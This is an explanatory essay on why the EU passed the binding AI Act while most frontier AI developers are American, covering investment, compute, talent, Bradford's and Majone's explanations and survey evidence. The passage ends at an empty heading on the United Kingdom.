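# Why Europe Passed Binding AI Law First While Most Frontier AI Developers Are American

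## Where frontier AI is built and where it is regulated

Most of the companies that train the most capable AI models are American, while the broadest binding law on AI is European. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and the US Congress has passed no general law on AI. The European Union (EU), a bloc of 27 countries with very few companies that train frontier models, passed Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, usually called the AI Act, in 2024. As a result, officials in Brussels supervise models that engineers in San Francisco train. In November 2026, for example, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

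### Terms and institutions

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That group can change with every round of releases, which complicates drafting a law, because a company has to be able to tell whether the law applies to it. California's 2025 statute, SB 53, uses a fixed threshold. It defines a frontier developer as any person who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a broad model on which others can build) with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the National Law Review. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

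The AI Act instead uses the term "general-purpose AI model". *Article 3* defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not reached the market. The Act sets extra duties for models with systemic risk, roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models on record, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. This category is the closest EU law comes to defining the frontier. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models.

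Binding law is a rule that a public authority can enforce against a company whether or not the company agreed to it. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about the most advanced models, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the European market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents these powers as a fallback if technical talks with a company fail. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) judged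 that they made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator".

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them. Voters across the 27 member states elect the European Parliament. The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from the national governments. Parliament and the Council can both amend the Commission's proposals, which under the usual procedure become law only when both adopt the same text. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence.

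### Where the models come from

The American lead is usually measured by counting models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, attributes 50 notable models released in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea and 2 to Europe. The American share is a little over half of the 95 models in the dataset for that year. A few companies account for most of the American models: OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. The only non-American organisation in the same range is the Chinese company Alibaba, with 11.

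The research group Epoch AI judges which models are "notable", picking them by hand on criteria such as an advance in the state of the art, historical significance or a high citation rate. Stanford HAI warns that the resulting list is not a census. A model counts for a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so a model from an international team can count for several countries. The figures are as of 12 February 2026, and totals for past years change as Epoch AI finds and adds older models.

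None of this measures the frontier directly. The University of Illinois has three notable models for 2025, the same number as Meta, but it is not considered a frontier developer. A company that releases many models also scores higher than one that puts the same effort into a single large model. Training compute might be a better measure because it tracks the scale of the effort, but the leading American companies no longer report it. Stanford HAI finds that American models still use more computing power than Chinese ones, but says it cannot fully substantiate the comparison for recent years because of the missing data.

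No plausible change to the count's criteria would close the gap between fifty and two, but the gap between fifty and thirty is much weaker evidence of how far apart the best American and Chinese models are. Other tallies give different numbers in the same order. *AI power play* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) puts the United States at 40 foundation models, China at 15 and Europe at 3, and concludes that the EU is behind "on nearly every key metric except regulation".

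### Who has binding rules

The table covers the main jurisdictions in this comparison as of December 2026. It omits some AI laws elsewhere, such as the general AI law South Korea has since adopted.

| Jurisdiction | Main binding rules on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, covering all sectors and general-purpose models | In force since August 2024; applies in stages until August 2028 |
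| Italy | National AI law of September 2025, a supplement to the AI Act | In force |
| Council of Europe | Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | 21 signatories, one ratification; not in force as of October 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law; existing regulators apply existing law | Has signed the convention but not ratified it |
| United States, federal | No general AI law; the Take It Down Act covers intimate images, including deepfakes | Act signed in May 2025 |
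| United States, states | Various, including California's SB 53 on frontier developers | In force; a presidential order of December 2025 seeks to limit state AI laws |
| China | Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and labelling | In force, the earliest since March 2022 |

The AI Act began as a Commission proposal in 2021. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) traces the chapter on general-purpose models to later changes by Parliament and the Council. The copy of the Act at Springlex (2024) records that Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. It entered into force on 1 August. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk, which depend on what an AI system is for. The Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems,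 such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, must meet detailed requirements. A third group has only transparency duties, such as labelling synthetic content, and the rest, which is most AI, has none. General-purpose models have their own rules, which depend on capability. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement of both from 2 August 2026. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect only days ago, on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). An amending law of 2026, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027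 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without a national law to implement it. Member states can still pass their own AI laws alongside it. Italy was the first to do so, on 17 September 2025. Its law complements the EU rules and defines the roles of national institutions, according to Stanford HAI's summary. Greece's parliament passed its own AI bill on 16 July 2026, as iefimerida.gr reported in *Υπερψηφίστηκε το σχέδιο Νόμου για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026).

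The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, including the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine, and is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) calls its convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it. Signatories become parties only if they ratify the treaty, which takes effect after five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists one ratification, in May 2026, by the EU, which is not a member state. Even in force, the treaty would probably change little for companies selling in the EU, because the EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private firms through the AI Act.

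### How well the contrast holds

China had binding rules on AI before the EU did. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Under these rules, companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and must file details of their algorithms with the regulator if a service can sway public opinion. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic images, audio, video and text, followed in January 2023. The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, nine months before the Council's final vote on the AI Act. They require lawful sources of training data, security assessments for services that can influence public opinion, and output in keeping with "core socialist values".

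These are real obligations on some of the same products that the AI Act covers, but Chinese regulators wrote separate rules for each technology as it spread, with control of public information as a central aim, whereas the EU passed a single statute for all sectors. China's generative AI measures also reach only services offered to the public in mainland China. On its web page about the Act, the Commission describes it both as the "first-ever legal framework on AI", which is hard to defend given the Chinese rules, and as the first "comprehensive" one, which is much easier to defend. China has stayed ahead on labelling AI-generated content. Its regulators completed mandatory labelling rules in March 2025 and began to apply them that year, whereas the EU's labelling duties started in August 2026.

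The label "American" also needs some care, because Google DeepMind, one of the world's strongest frontier laboratories, has its headquarters in London. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its research group in California, in 2023. The AI Index counts DeepMind's research under Google in its tally of organisations, and its tally by country lists just one notable model for the United Kingdom in 2025. The label therefore describes who owns and finances the laboratory better than where all its researchers work. DeepMind's presence in London is also evidence against the idea that America leads because Europeans are unable to do the research.

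London is also outside the EU, which the United Kingdom left in 2020. "Europe" nearly always means the EU in discussions of AI law, but often means the whole continent in discussions of the AI industry. The two European models in the Stanford count appear to be one French and one British, which would leave the EU with a single notable model in 2025. Setting the AI Act beside the figure for Europe therefore compares two different territories and slightly overstates the EU's output of notable models.

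The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy organisation, objects to the whole contrast between American innovation and European regulation. Its *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* reports on a December 2025 trip to Paris and Brussels by three American state legislators, a Republican from Utah and Democrats from Virginia and Massachusetts. The legislators were keen on new AI rules, while many of the EU officials they met wanted to lighten theirs. Three lawmakers who already specialise in technology are a poor sample of American opinion, but the legislative record shows a similar pattern. California and other states have passed AI laws, although Congress has not, and the EU has since postponed its high-risk rules.

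That postponement has a limited effect on frontier developers because it covers AI systems in sensitive uses. A company that only supplies the underlying model is mostly subject to the separate chapter on general-purpose models, which the Commission can already enforce. The main concession on timing for these companies predates the AI Omnibus. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

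## Why most frontier developers are American

A company building a frontier model has to raise money long before it has much to sell. It spends that money on chips, data centres and researchers, trains a model, and sells access to it. Sales help it raise the next, larger sum. A company that runs short at one stage usually starts the next one further behind. The United States has an advantage at every stage, but a far larger one in money than in researchers.

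### Money, chips and people

Stanford HAI gives these figures for private investment in AI companies, such as venture capital, in 2025:

| | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $20.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Part of it in generative AI | $163.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Change in private AI investment since 2024 | +160.2% | +7.2% | +32.2% |
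| Newly funded AI companies | 1,953 | 639 | 161 |

Europe had a third as many newly funded AI companies as the United States, but a fourteenth of the investment, and about a fiftieth of the investment in generative AI. The funding gap comes mostly from very large rounds. Only 28 deals worldwide exceeded $1 billion in 2025. OpenAI's $40 billion round that March was almost twice Europe's total for the year, and California alone received $218 billion.

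The table leaves out the profits that Google and Meta use to pay for much of their AI work, so the American lead over Europe is bigger than it looks. It also leaves out an estimated $184 billion that Chinese government funds put into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, so the lead over China is smaller than it looks.

Much of the money goes to computing. According to Epoch AI figures reprinted by Stanford HAI, computing cost OpenAI $16.3 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion. OpenAI's computing costs alone equalled more than three-quarters of all private AI investment in Europe that year. Both companies rent most of their capacity, and the biggest cloud providers are also American. OpenAI has signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle that starts in 2027, and Google has committed $40 billion to data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas. American companies also design most of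 the chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's account for much of the rest. But a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly every leading AI chip, so the American advantage lies in design and buying power.

The United States has 5,427 data centres, against 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 322 in France, according to Stanford HAI. These counts are only a rough guide to AI capacity, because a small server hall is counted the same as a site that trains frontier models.

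European governments have kept up with North American ones in the number of AI supercomputing clusters they back. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed clusters in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, compared with 41 in North America. Much of the European growth came from EuroHPC, a joint programme of the EU and national governments. But private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity, and Europe has had no private build-out comparable to the American one.

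The gap in AI researchers is much narrower. Stanford HAI uses a dataset that identifies AI researchers and inventors outside China by their papers, data and models. It lists about 220,500 in the United States and about 165,000, three-quarters as many, in the ten European countries it covers. Switzerland, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands all have more per head than the United States. The American lead is larger among the much smaller group who could lead a frontier training run, but the count is too broad to show where they live and work.

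Early revenue probably explains less of the American lead than one might expect. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $25 billion by early 2026 and Anthropic's about $19 billion, while Mistral's was about $400 million. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released five notable models in 2025, paid for by investors well ahead of sales, and the latest estimate of its revenue was only $428 million. The figures come from company statements and press reports, and Stanford HAI treats them as rough.

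### Bradford's explanation

The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, traces the transatlantic gap in technology to differences in market size, capital, bankruptcy law and immigration. She mentions labour law only briefly there, but in a short summary of the article Bradford lists it as a fifth factor. She is arguing against the belief that strict digital rules caused the gap. Vice President JD Vance took that line at an international AI summit in early 2025, when he told the EU that its rules had held back its technology, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*

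Software costs a lot to write and very little to copy, so a company gains from reaching many customers quickly. An American start-up can sell across a large country in one language and under broadly similar rules. In the EU it faces 24 official languages, separate tax registrations, and national laws that differ even where an EU directive is meant to align them. In a 2019 survey that Bradford cites, over 60% of European businesses called value-added tax procedures a significant obstacle in the single market. In 2015, cross-border sales made up only 4% of the digital services used in the EU. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, conceded in 2020 that the EU "never gave European businesses a full single market". Bradford uses this fragmentation to defend EU regulation, arguing that without the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy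 law, companies would face up to 27 national regimes instead of one.

The argument fits online shops and video services, Bradford's main examples, better than frontier AI. A bookseller needs different stock for Finland and Portugal, but one language model can answer in both Finnish and Portuguese, and OpenAI could sell ChatGPT across Europe without building a separate business in each country. Fragmentation probably does more harm to companies that build products on top of models. In health care, one of Bradford's cases, European systems lack common standards for records and data, which makes it hard to sell the same AI tool in several countries.

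Her argument about capital applies much more directly. European start-ups have traditionally relied on banks, which lend cautiously. American ones turned to venture capital funds, which accept many failures for a few very large gains. Much of the difference comes from who supplies those funds. In the 1990s, institutional investors such as pension funds provided 56% to 76% of American venture capital, but 13% to 34% of European venture capital. The United States loosened its rules on pension fund investments in the late 1970s, and by some estimates the money in venture funds rose tenfold in the early 1980s. Rich university endowments added more. European pension funds still face tight limits on such investments, and few European universities have large endowments.

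Europe's shortage of venture capital appears late in a company's growth. Bradford reports that Europeans can often raise a first round, but that European venture funding as a share of American funding falls by about half by the large "D" and "E" rounds. Frontier AI depends on enormous late rounds, so the shortage should hurt it more than ordinary software, and the 2025 investment figures are consistent with this. American investors can fund European companies, but Bradford says venture investors favour companies near their own offices, where they know the founders and can monitor the business. She adds that this is changing, and that American venture investment in Europe tripled between 2020 and 2021.

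Bankruptcy law affects whether people start companies. Founders often use their own savings or personal credit before they find professional investors, so if the company fails, they may go bankrupt too. American law generally frees them from their debts sooner and makes it easier for a failing firm to keep trading while it reorganises. Bradford relies on the legal scholar John Armour, whose comparison of the United States with ten European jurisdictions found harsher personal insolvency laws in Europe and linked them to less risk-taking. She acknowledges that the findings are mixed and that research on a Finnish reform found no effect. Sweden is among the harshest countries in the ranking she uses, yet it produced Spotify, the one European technology company that she thinks internet users worldwide might recognise.

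For frontier AI, bankruptcy law is probably the weakest of her factors, because researchers with the right record can raise very large sums at the start, as Mistral's founders did, and do not need to risk their own savings.

Many founders and researchers in American AI are immigrants. Of the 50 companies on Forbes's 2019 list of promising North American AI start-ups, 66% had at least one immigrant founder, and 72% of those founders had come to the United States to study. Bradford also cites a survey of top AI researchers in which 60% worked at American institutions and 11% in Europe. Over half of those in the United States were immigrants or foreign nationals. The EU has no single visa that lets a foreign engineer enter and then move freely among all its member states. It also loses some of its own people. Ali Ghodsi left Sweden in 2009, planning to spend one year at the University of California,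 Berkeley, but stayed and co-founded Databricks, a data and AI company. Pay also draws people to the United States. A 2017 study by the venture firm Index Ventures found that employees of American start-ups received about twice the share of stock options that European employees did.

This advantage has shrunk quickly. Stanford HAI finds that the net flow of AI researchers and inventors into the United States, on a twelve-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Its summary describes an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of people moving to the country, including an 80% drop in the last year, but the underlying measure is arrivals minus departures, so some of the fall may come from people leaving. The data also exclude talent in China, where many of America's top researchers took their first degrees. The United Kingdom had a small net gain in 2025 and Germany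 a small net loss, so Europe has not clearly benefited. The United States still attracts more of these people than it loses and has far more of them than any other country in the data, so any effect on its laboratories would probably take years to appear.

Labour law affects how fast companies can shift resources and how easily ideas spread between them. An employer that can dismiss staff cheaply risks less by hiring them on generous terms, and Bradford points to American technology firms that dropped projects and laid off thousands of workers to shift resources into generative AI. California also does not enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from leaving to join or start a rival, while several EU countries recognise them. Lobel and Lemley (2021) argue that California's policy produced more and faster innovation, because when an employer did not want to use a good idea, employees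 could take it elsewhere.

Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers started Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in its first round in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion. Few places outside California would have offered them both the legal freedom to start a rival company and the money to do it. Californian employers do have other ways to restrain people who leave, such as lawsuits over trade secrets, which Google used in its court fight with Uber over a departed engineer.

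Bradford does not try to measure how much each factor contributes, and says this would be hard. The United Kingdom provides a partial test because it is English-speaking, has Europe's most developed capital markets by her account, and is no longer in the EU. It still drew only $5.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025, about a fiftieth of the American figure, so being outside the AI Act has evidently not been enough to close the gap. The test is only partial because the United Kingdom kept a privacy law very close to the GDPR.

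### DeepMind's sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to pursue long-term research into general AI. They had assembled one of the strongest research teams in the field by January 2014, when Google bought the company for a reported price of about £400 million. DeepMind had no product that could have funded computing on a growing scale, while Google had its own data centres and the profits from search advertising.

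A shortage of large-scale European capital explains DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google much better than EU digital regulation does. The United Kingdom was still a member state, but the EU did not adopt the GDPR until 2016 or the AI Act until 2024. Still, nobody can know whether the founders would have turned Google down if a European investor had offered them comparable resources. OpenAI later took billions of dollars from Microsoft without selling itself outright, but that kind of arrangement was not an obvious option for a research laboratory in 2014.

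Most of the researchers stayed in Europe, and some started companies there. Arthur Mensch worked for DeepMind in Paris before he co-founded Mistral in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta's Paris laboratory. All three founders of the EU's best-known model developer had thus worked for American companies without having to leave France.

### Mistral beside Anthropic

Mistral's first large investors were American as well. The Californian venture firm Lightspeed led a €105 million round in June 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz, also from California, led a €385 million round that December, according to the investment research site Sacra. The later money came from elsewhere. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in a €1.7 billion round in September 2025 and became the largest shareholder. In September 2026, Samsung led a €3 billion round,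 alongside the Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral, calls this the largest equity round ever by a European technology company.

Mistral's funding doesn't quite fit the pattern Bradford describes, in which European start-ups find early money fairly easily and then depend on American investors to grow. Mistral went to California first and raised its largest sums from Dutch and South Korean industry. Her point about the size of late rounds holds up better. The French Tech Journal (2026) notes that Anthropic, which is only two years older, had raised around $100 billion in 2026 by the time of Mistral's round. That is nearly thirty times Europe's record and more than ten times the little over €8 billion that all French start-ups together had raised in the year to that point.

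The difference in computing power is similar in scale. Seven banks lent Mistral $830 million to install and run 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, according to Linklaters, which advised the banks. CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* puts the site's capacity at 44 megawatts. That would add roughly 0.15% to the capacity of the world's AI data centres, which was about 29,600 megawatts at the end of 2025, based on Stanford HAI figures. Mistral plans to reach 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, well under 1% of the 2025 world total, according to TechCentral.ie's *French start-up Mistral raises $830m for data centre in Paris* (2026). Anthropic spent about eight times as much on computing in 2025 as Mistral borrowed. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic was mostly renting capacity for a year while Mistral was buying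 equipment that will last for several.

Anthropic is also well ahead on models. Stanford HAI's count for 2025 includes seven from Anthropic and one from all of France. Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 was almost fifty times Mistral's. Mistral has partly chosen a different market. It publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of its models and lets customers run models on their own machines, which Sacra says suits those with sensitive data. Such customers may care more about control than about having the best model. Mistral can therefore grow into a substantial business without reaching the frontier, so its record funding round is weak evidence that it is catching up.

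### What came before EU digital law

Several American advantages are much older than the rules that critics of the EU blame. Bradford traces America's lenient bankruptcy law to the nineteenth century, when creditors had more to gain from keeping a bankrupt railway running than from selling its track. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, financed the forerunner of the internet during the Cold War. Pension funds began investing in venture funds in the late 1970s.

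Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, when EU digital law was fairly permissive. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 spared online platforms any general duty to monitor what users posted, much as American law did, and its 1995 data protection rules were weaker than the GDPR. The Commission did not open its first antitrust investigation of Google until 2010. No comparable European company emerged in those years. This is the strongest part of Bradford's case, since the stricter EU rules came too late to have stopped one. Google and Meta now pay for their AI models largely with profits from businesses they built in that period.

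Much of the present gap is recent. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021, after the EU had adopted the GDPR in 2016 and begun applying it in 2018. The AI Act was still a draft when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it can hardly explain why no European company released such a product first. In 2025, after the Act had entered into force, private AI investment grew by 160% in the United States and 7% in Europe. The Act could have deterred investors by then, and the GDPR could have done so for longer. The dates don't show whether either law did, because the older American lead in capital would probably have widened the gap in those years even without them.

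## Why the European Union was able and willing to legislate

The EU was able to legislate because its legal system can turn a widely shared worry into binding law for 27 countries at once. Having few frontier developers does not by itself explain the law, since most countries have none and most also lack a general AI law. The EU's motives are harder to establish, and none of the four usual explanations fits all the evidence.

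### The power to legislate

The EU can pass laws only where its treaties allow, and the treaties do not mention AI. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. According to the preamble in the Council of the EU's published text, diverging national rules on AI could fragment that market and leave companies unsure of the law, so the EU should set uniform obligations. A separate treaty article on personal data supports the limits on police use of remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition.

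When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, there was hardly any national AI law to harmonise. The first, Italy's, came four years later. The EU could still legislate under Article 114, because its Court of Justice accepts that the article can be used to prevent future barriers to trade if they are likely to appear. The article has limits, and in 2000 the court struck down a general ban on tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on items such as posters and ashtrays did nothing to help trade between member states. An AI law is much less open to that objection, since software crosses borders easily and a developer would otherwise have to deal with each country's rules.

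Article 114 also makes a law easier to pass. The Council decides by qualified majority, which normally means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Unlike with EU tax measures, no single government can veto the law. Parliament and the Council used Article 114 again for the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

Other international bodies wanted to guide AI but could not bind anyone. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted another in 2021, which 193 countries signed. Both recommendations address governments, which are free to ignore them. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 documents on AI from international bodies, and the AI Act was the only regulation among them. Individuals can rely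 on an EU regulation against companies in national courts.

The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. It therefore controls the timing and writes the first draft. It prepared for AI legislation over several years. Twenty-five European countries signed a declaration of cooperation in 2018, the Commission published a coordinated plan that December, and ethics guidelines followed in 2019.

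### The product-safety template

The Commission also had a type of law ready to adapt. Since the 1980s, the EU has regulated toys, machinery, lifts and many other products in roughly the same way. The law sets general safety requirements, and European standards bodies, in which industry plays a large part, work out the technical details. Products that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. The manufacturer checks its own product or, for some riskier goods, pays an outside assessor to do so. It then attaches the CE mark and can sell the product in every member state. National authorities monitor the market and can order unsafe goods withdrawn.

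The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems closely follow the EU's product-safety model. A company selling software that sorts job applications must meet requirements that include data quality, documentation and human oversight, assess whether the software complies, and attach a CE mark. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) describes the Act as both a technical regulation and a rights-based instrument, because it uses product-safety provisions to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

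Product-safety law is an awkward way to protect fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on how hot the outside of a toaster may get, but there is no comparable test for whether hiring software treats applicants fairly. The EU chose this approach partly because it has only limited powers to regulate fundamental rights as such. Almada and Anca Radu, another legal scholar, have argued that because of these limits the Act is not necessarily stricter than the laws other countries might adopt. Product-safety law also assumes that a product has a known use, which caused trouble when the 2021–2024 negotiations turned to general-purpose models.

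### Four explanations of the motive

In *Market Integration and Regulation* (1991), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone explained the growth of European regulation, starting with the small budget of the European Community, the EU's predecessor. The budget was about 1.2% of members' combined GDP, and over 70% of it went to farm support and other redistributive programmes. The rest could not pay for large programmes in industry or research. Rules cost the Commission very little, because companies pay to comply with them and member states pay to enforce them. Majone concluded that the Commission could increase its role only by regulating more.

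Majone's best example is environmental law. The Community's founding treaty did not mention the environment, yet the Community produced almost 200 environmental measures between 1967 and 1987. The annual number rose from one in 1969 to 24 in 1985, through budget crises and long periods of pessimism about European integration. Majone later became more critical. *From regulatory state to a democratic default* (2014) argues that because the people who write rules don't bear their costs, rules are often more numerous and detailed than any benefit they could reasonably bring would justify.

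If Majone is right, the Commission should propose rules for a new technology even when the treaties don't mention it, and should be reluctant to give up powers once it has them. The AI Act fits the first prediction well. The AI Omnibus fits the second less well, since the Commission itself proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, but national authorities enforce most of those rules, so the Commission gave up little of its own power. The EU budget is still only about 1% of the bloc's national income, but a small budget is not necessary for a general AI law, because South Korea, a state with full powers of taxation, has passed one too.

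Bradford's book *Digital Empires* (2023) puts more weight on values. It contrasts Europe's rights-driven model of digital regulation with America's market-driven model and China's state-driven one. Under the European model, governments have a duty to protect individual rights and democracy and to ensure that the gains from technology are shared fairly. On this view, a biased hiring algorithm violates the applicant's rights, and the state should prevent that even if this somewhat hinders innovation.

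On this account, Europeans would restrain their own governments as well as companies, and the AI Act does both. It bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition, with exceptions, but it exempts military and national security uses entirely. The ban and the police restrictions are hard to explain as an attempt to gain power over American technology companies.

A third explanation comes from political economy. Economists in the tradition of George Stigler treat regulation as something politicians supply to interest groups in return for support. On this view, the companies that would bear the compliance costs of strict rules on frontier models are mostly in California and employ few European voters, while European citizens and business customers would get the benefits. European legislators would therefore be expected to treat foreign producers more strictly than their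 own. France and Germany did resist strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, when both had young developers to protect.

But the Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. It put most of its burden on companies that build or use high-risk systems, and many of those are European manufacturers, banks and employers. So the argument that foreign companies would bear the cost may help explain what legislators added later, but not why the Commission proposed the law. It also doesn't easily explain why California has legislated on laboratories that it hosts.

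The strategic explanation is digital sovereignty, Europe's ability to decide for itself how the technology it relies on should work. Supporters of digital sovereignty argue that Europe cannot quickly build rival chips and data centres but can set conditions for access to its market now, and some also hope to set world standards. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen included AI legislation and "technological sovereignty" in her 2019 programme. American critics call this protectionism. Almada cites a presidential action by Donald Trump in early 2025 as a sign that the United States would push back against European regulation it saw as "unfair".

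The AI Act is poorly designed to protect European companies from foreign rivals, because its duties are the same wherever a company is based. Mistral has to follow the same rules on general-purpose models as OpenAI, and the fixed costs of compliance are a heavier burden for Mistral because it is smaller. The charge of protectionism is stronger against the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU competition law for the largest online platforms, because most of the companies it covers are American. The milder claim, that European leaders wanted some control over technology they do not own, is much more plausible, but it is difficult to test because almost any rule for an imported technology would fit it.

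### Europe's lighter approach in the 1990s

The EU took a very different approach to the early internet. In December 1993, its heads of government requested a report on information networks from a group chaired by Martin Bangemann, a member of the Commission. The European Commission's *Europe and the global information society* (1994) urged the EU to "put its faith in market mechanisms". It recommended ending telecommunications monopolies and leaving investment to private companies, and it rejected subsidies and protectionism. The Commission followed with an action plan. CORDIS's *New action plan for global information society* described market forces and private investment as a central theme of the recommendations behind the plan.

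Europe was already behind the United States in computing at the time. The Bangemann group counted 34 personal computers per hundred people there and 10 in Europe. It warned that foreign suppliers were increasingly active in European markets, but concluded that Europe should open its markets faster. Dependence on foreign technology therefore doesn't automatically lead to stricter rules, which is a problem for both the strategic and the foreign-cost explanations.

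Majone's theory fits the events of 1994 better than it first appears to. It predicts that the Commission will seek a larger role, but gives little basis for predicting whether its rules will be strict or permissive. The Commission's budget was just as tight in 1994, and the group's programme would have given Brussels more to do, since it called for a common European regulatory approach and for action against national monopolies.

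The rights-based account needs qualification. Nearly all of the group's members ran large companies, including Siemens, Philips, Olivetti and IBM Europe, so the report is weak evidence of what the public wanted. In 1995, a year after the report, the EU adopted its first data protection directive, which used the internal market as the legal basis for protecting privacy, much as the AI Act now does for other rights. Concern for rights was already producing European law, alongside considerable optimism about technology. The reliance on regulators is newer. Majone's *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (1994) points out that European governments had long tried to protect the public by owning railways, telephone networks and power companies, whereas the United States regulated private ones.

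Nicklas Lundblad, who used to lead DeepMind's public policy work, argues in an article for CEPA, an American think tank, that Europe turned to regulation around 2010, when it lost confidence in its ability to innovate. The date is about right, but loss of confidence is only one possible cause. Another is that lawmakers had more to regulate, because by then a few companies held personal data on hundreds of millions of Europeans, which no internet company did in 1994.

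### What Europeans and Americans want

Surveys offer little evidence that Europeans are keener on AI regulation than Americans, which weakens the case that different values explain the transatlantic split. In a 25-country survey published in October 2025 by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Italians were about as worried, while the French and Germans were less so. In an earlier Pew survey, nearly six in ten Americans feared that their government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and about two in ten feared that it would go too far.

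Europeans also favour rules. In a 2025 Eurobarometer survey, the EU's own opinion poll, 84% said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Few people would disagree with that statement, and the question is too different from Pew's to show which public wants stricter law. All these surveys came after the Commission proposed the law in 2021, so people may partly have been reacting to ChatGPT or to the law itself.

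In Project Syndicate's *Anu Bradford Says More…*, Bradford argues that many Americans want Congress to tighten technology rules, but that corporate lobbying and political dysfunction have blocked legislation. Differences in public demand therefore probably explain only a small part of why Europe legislated first. Political traditions could still matter through officials, courts and parties, which opinion polls do not measure.

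### The United Kingdom's choice

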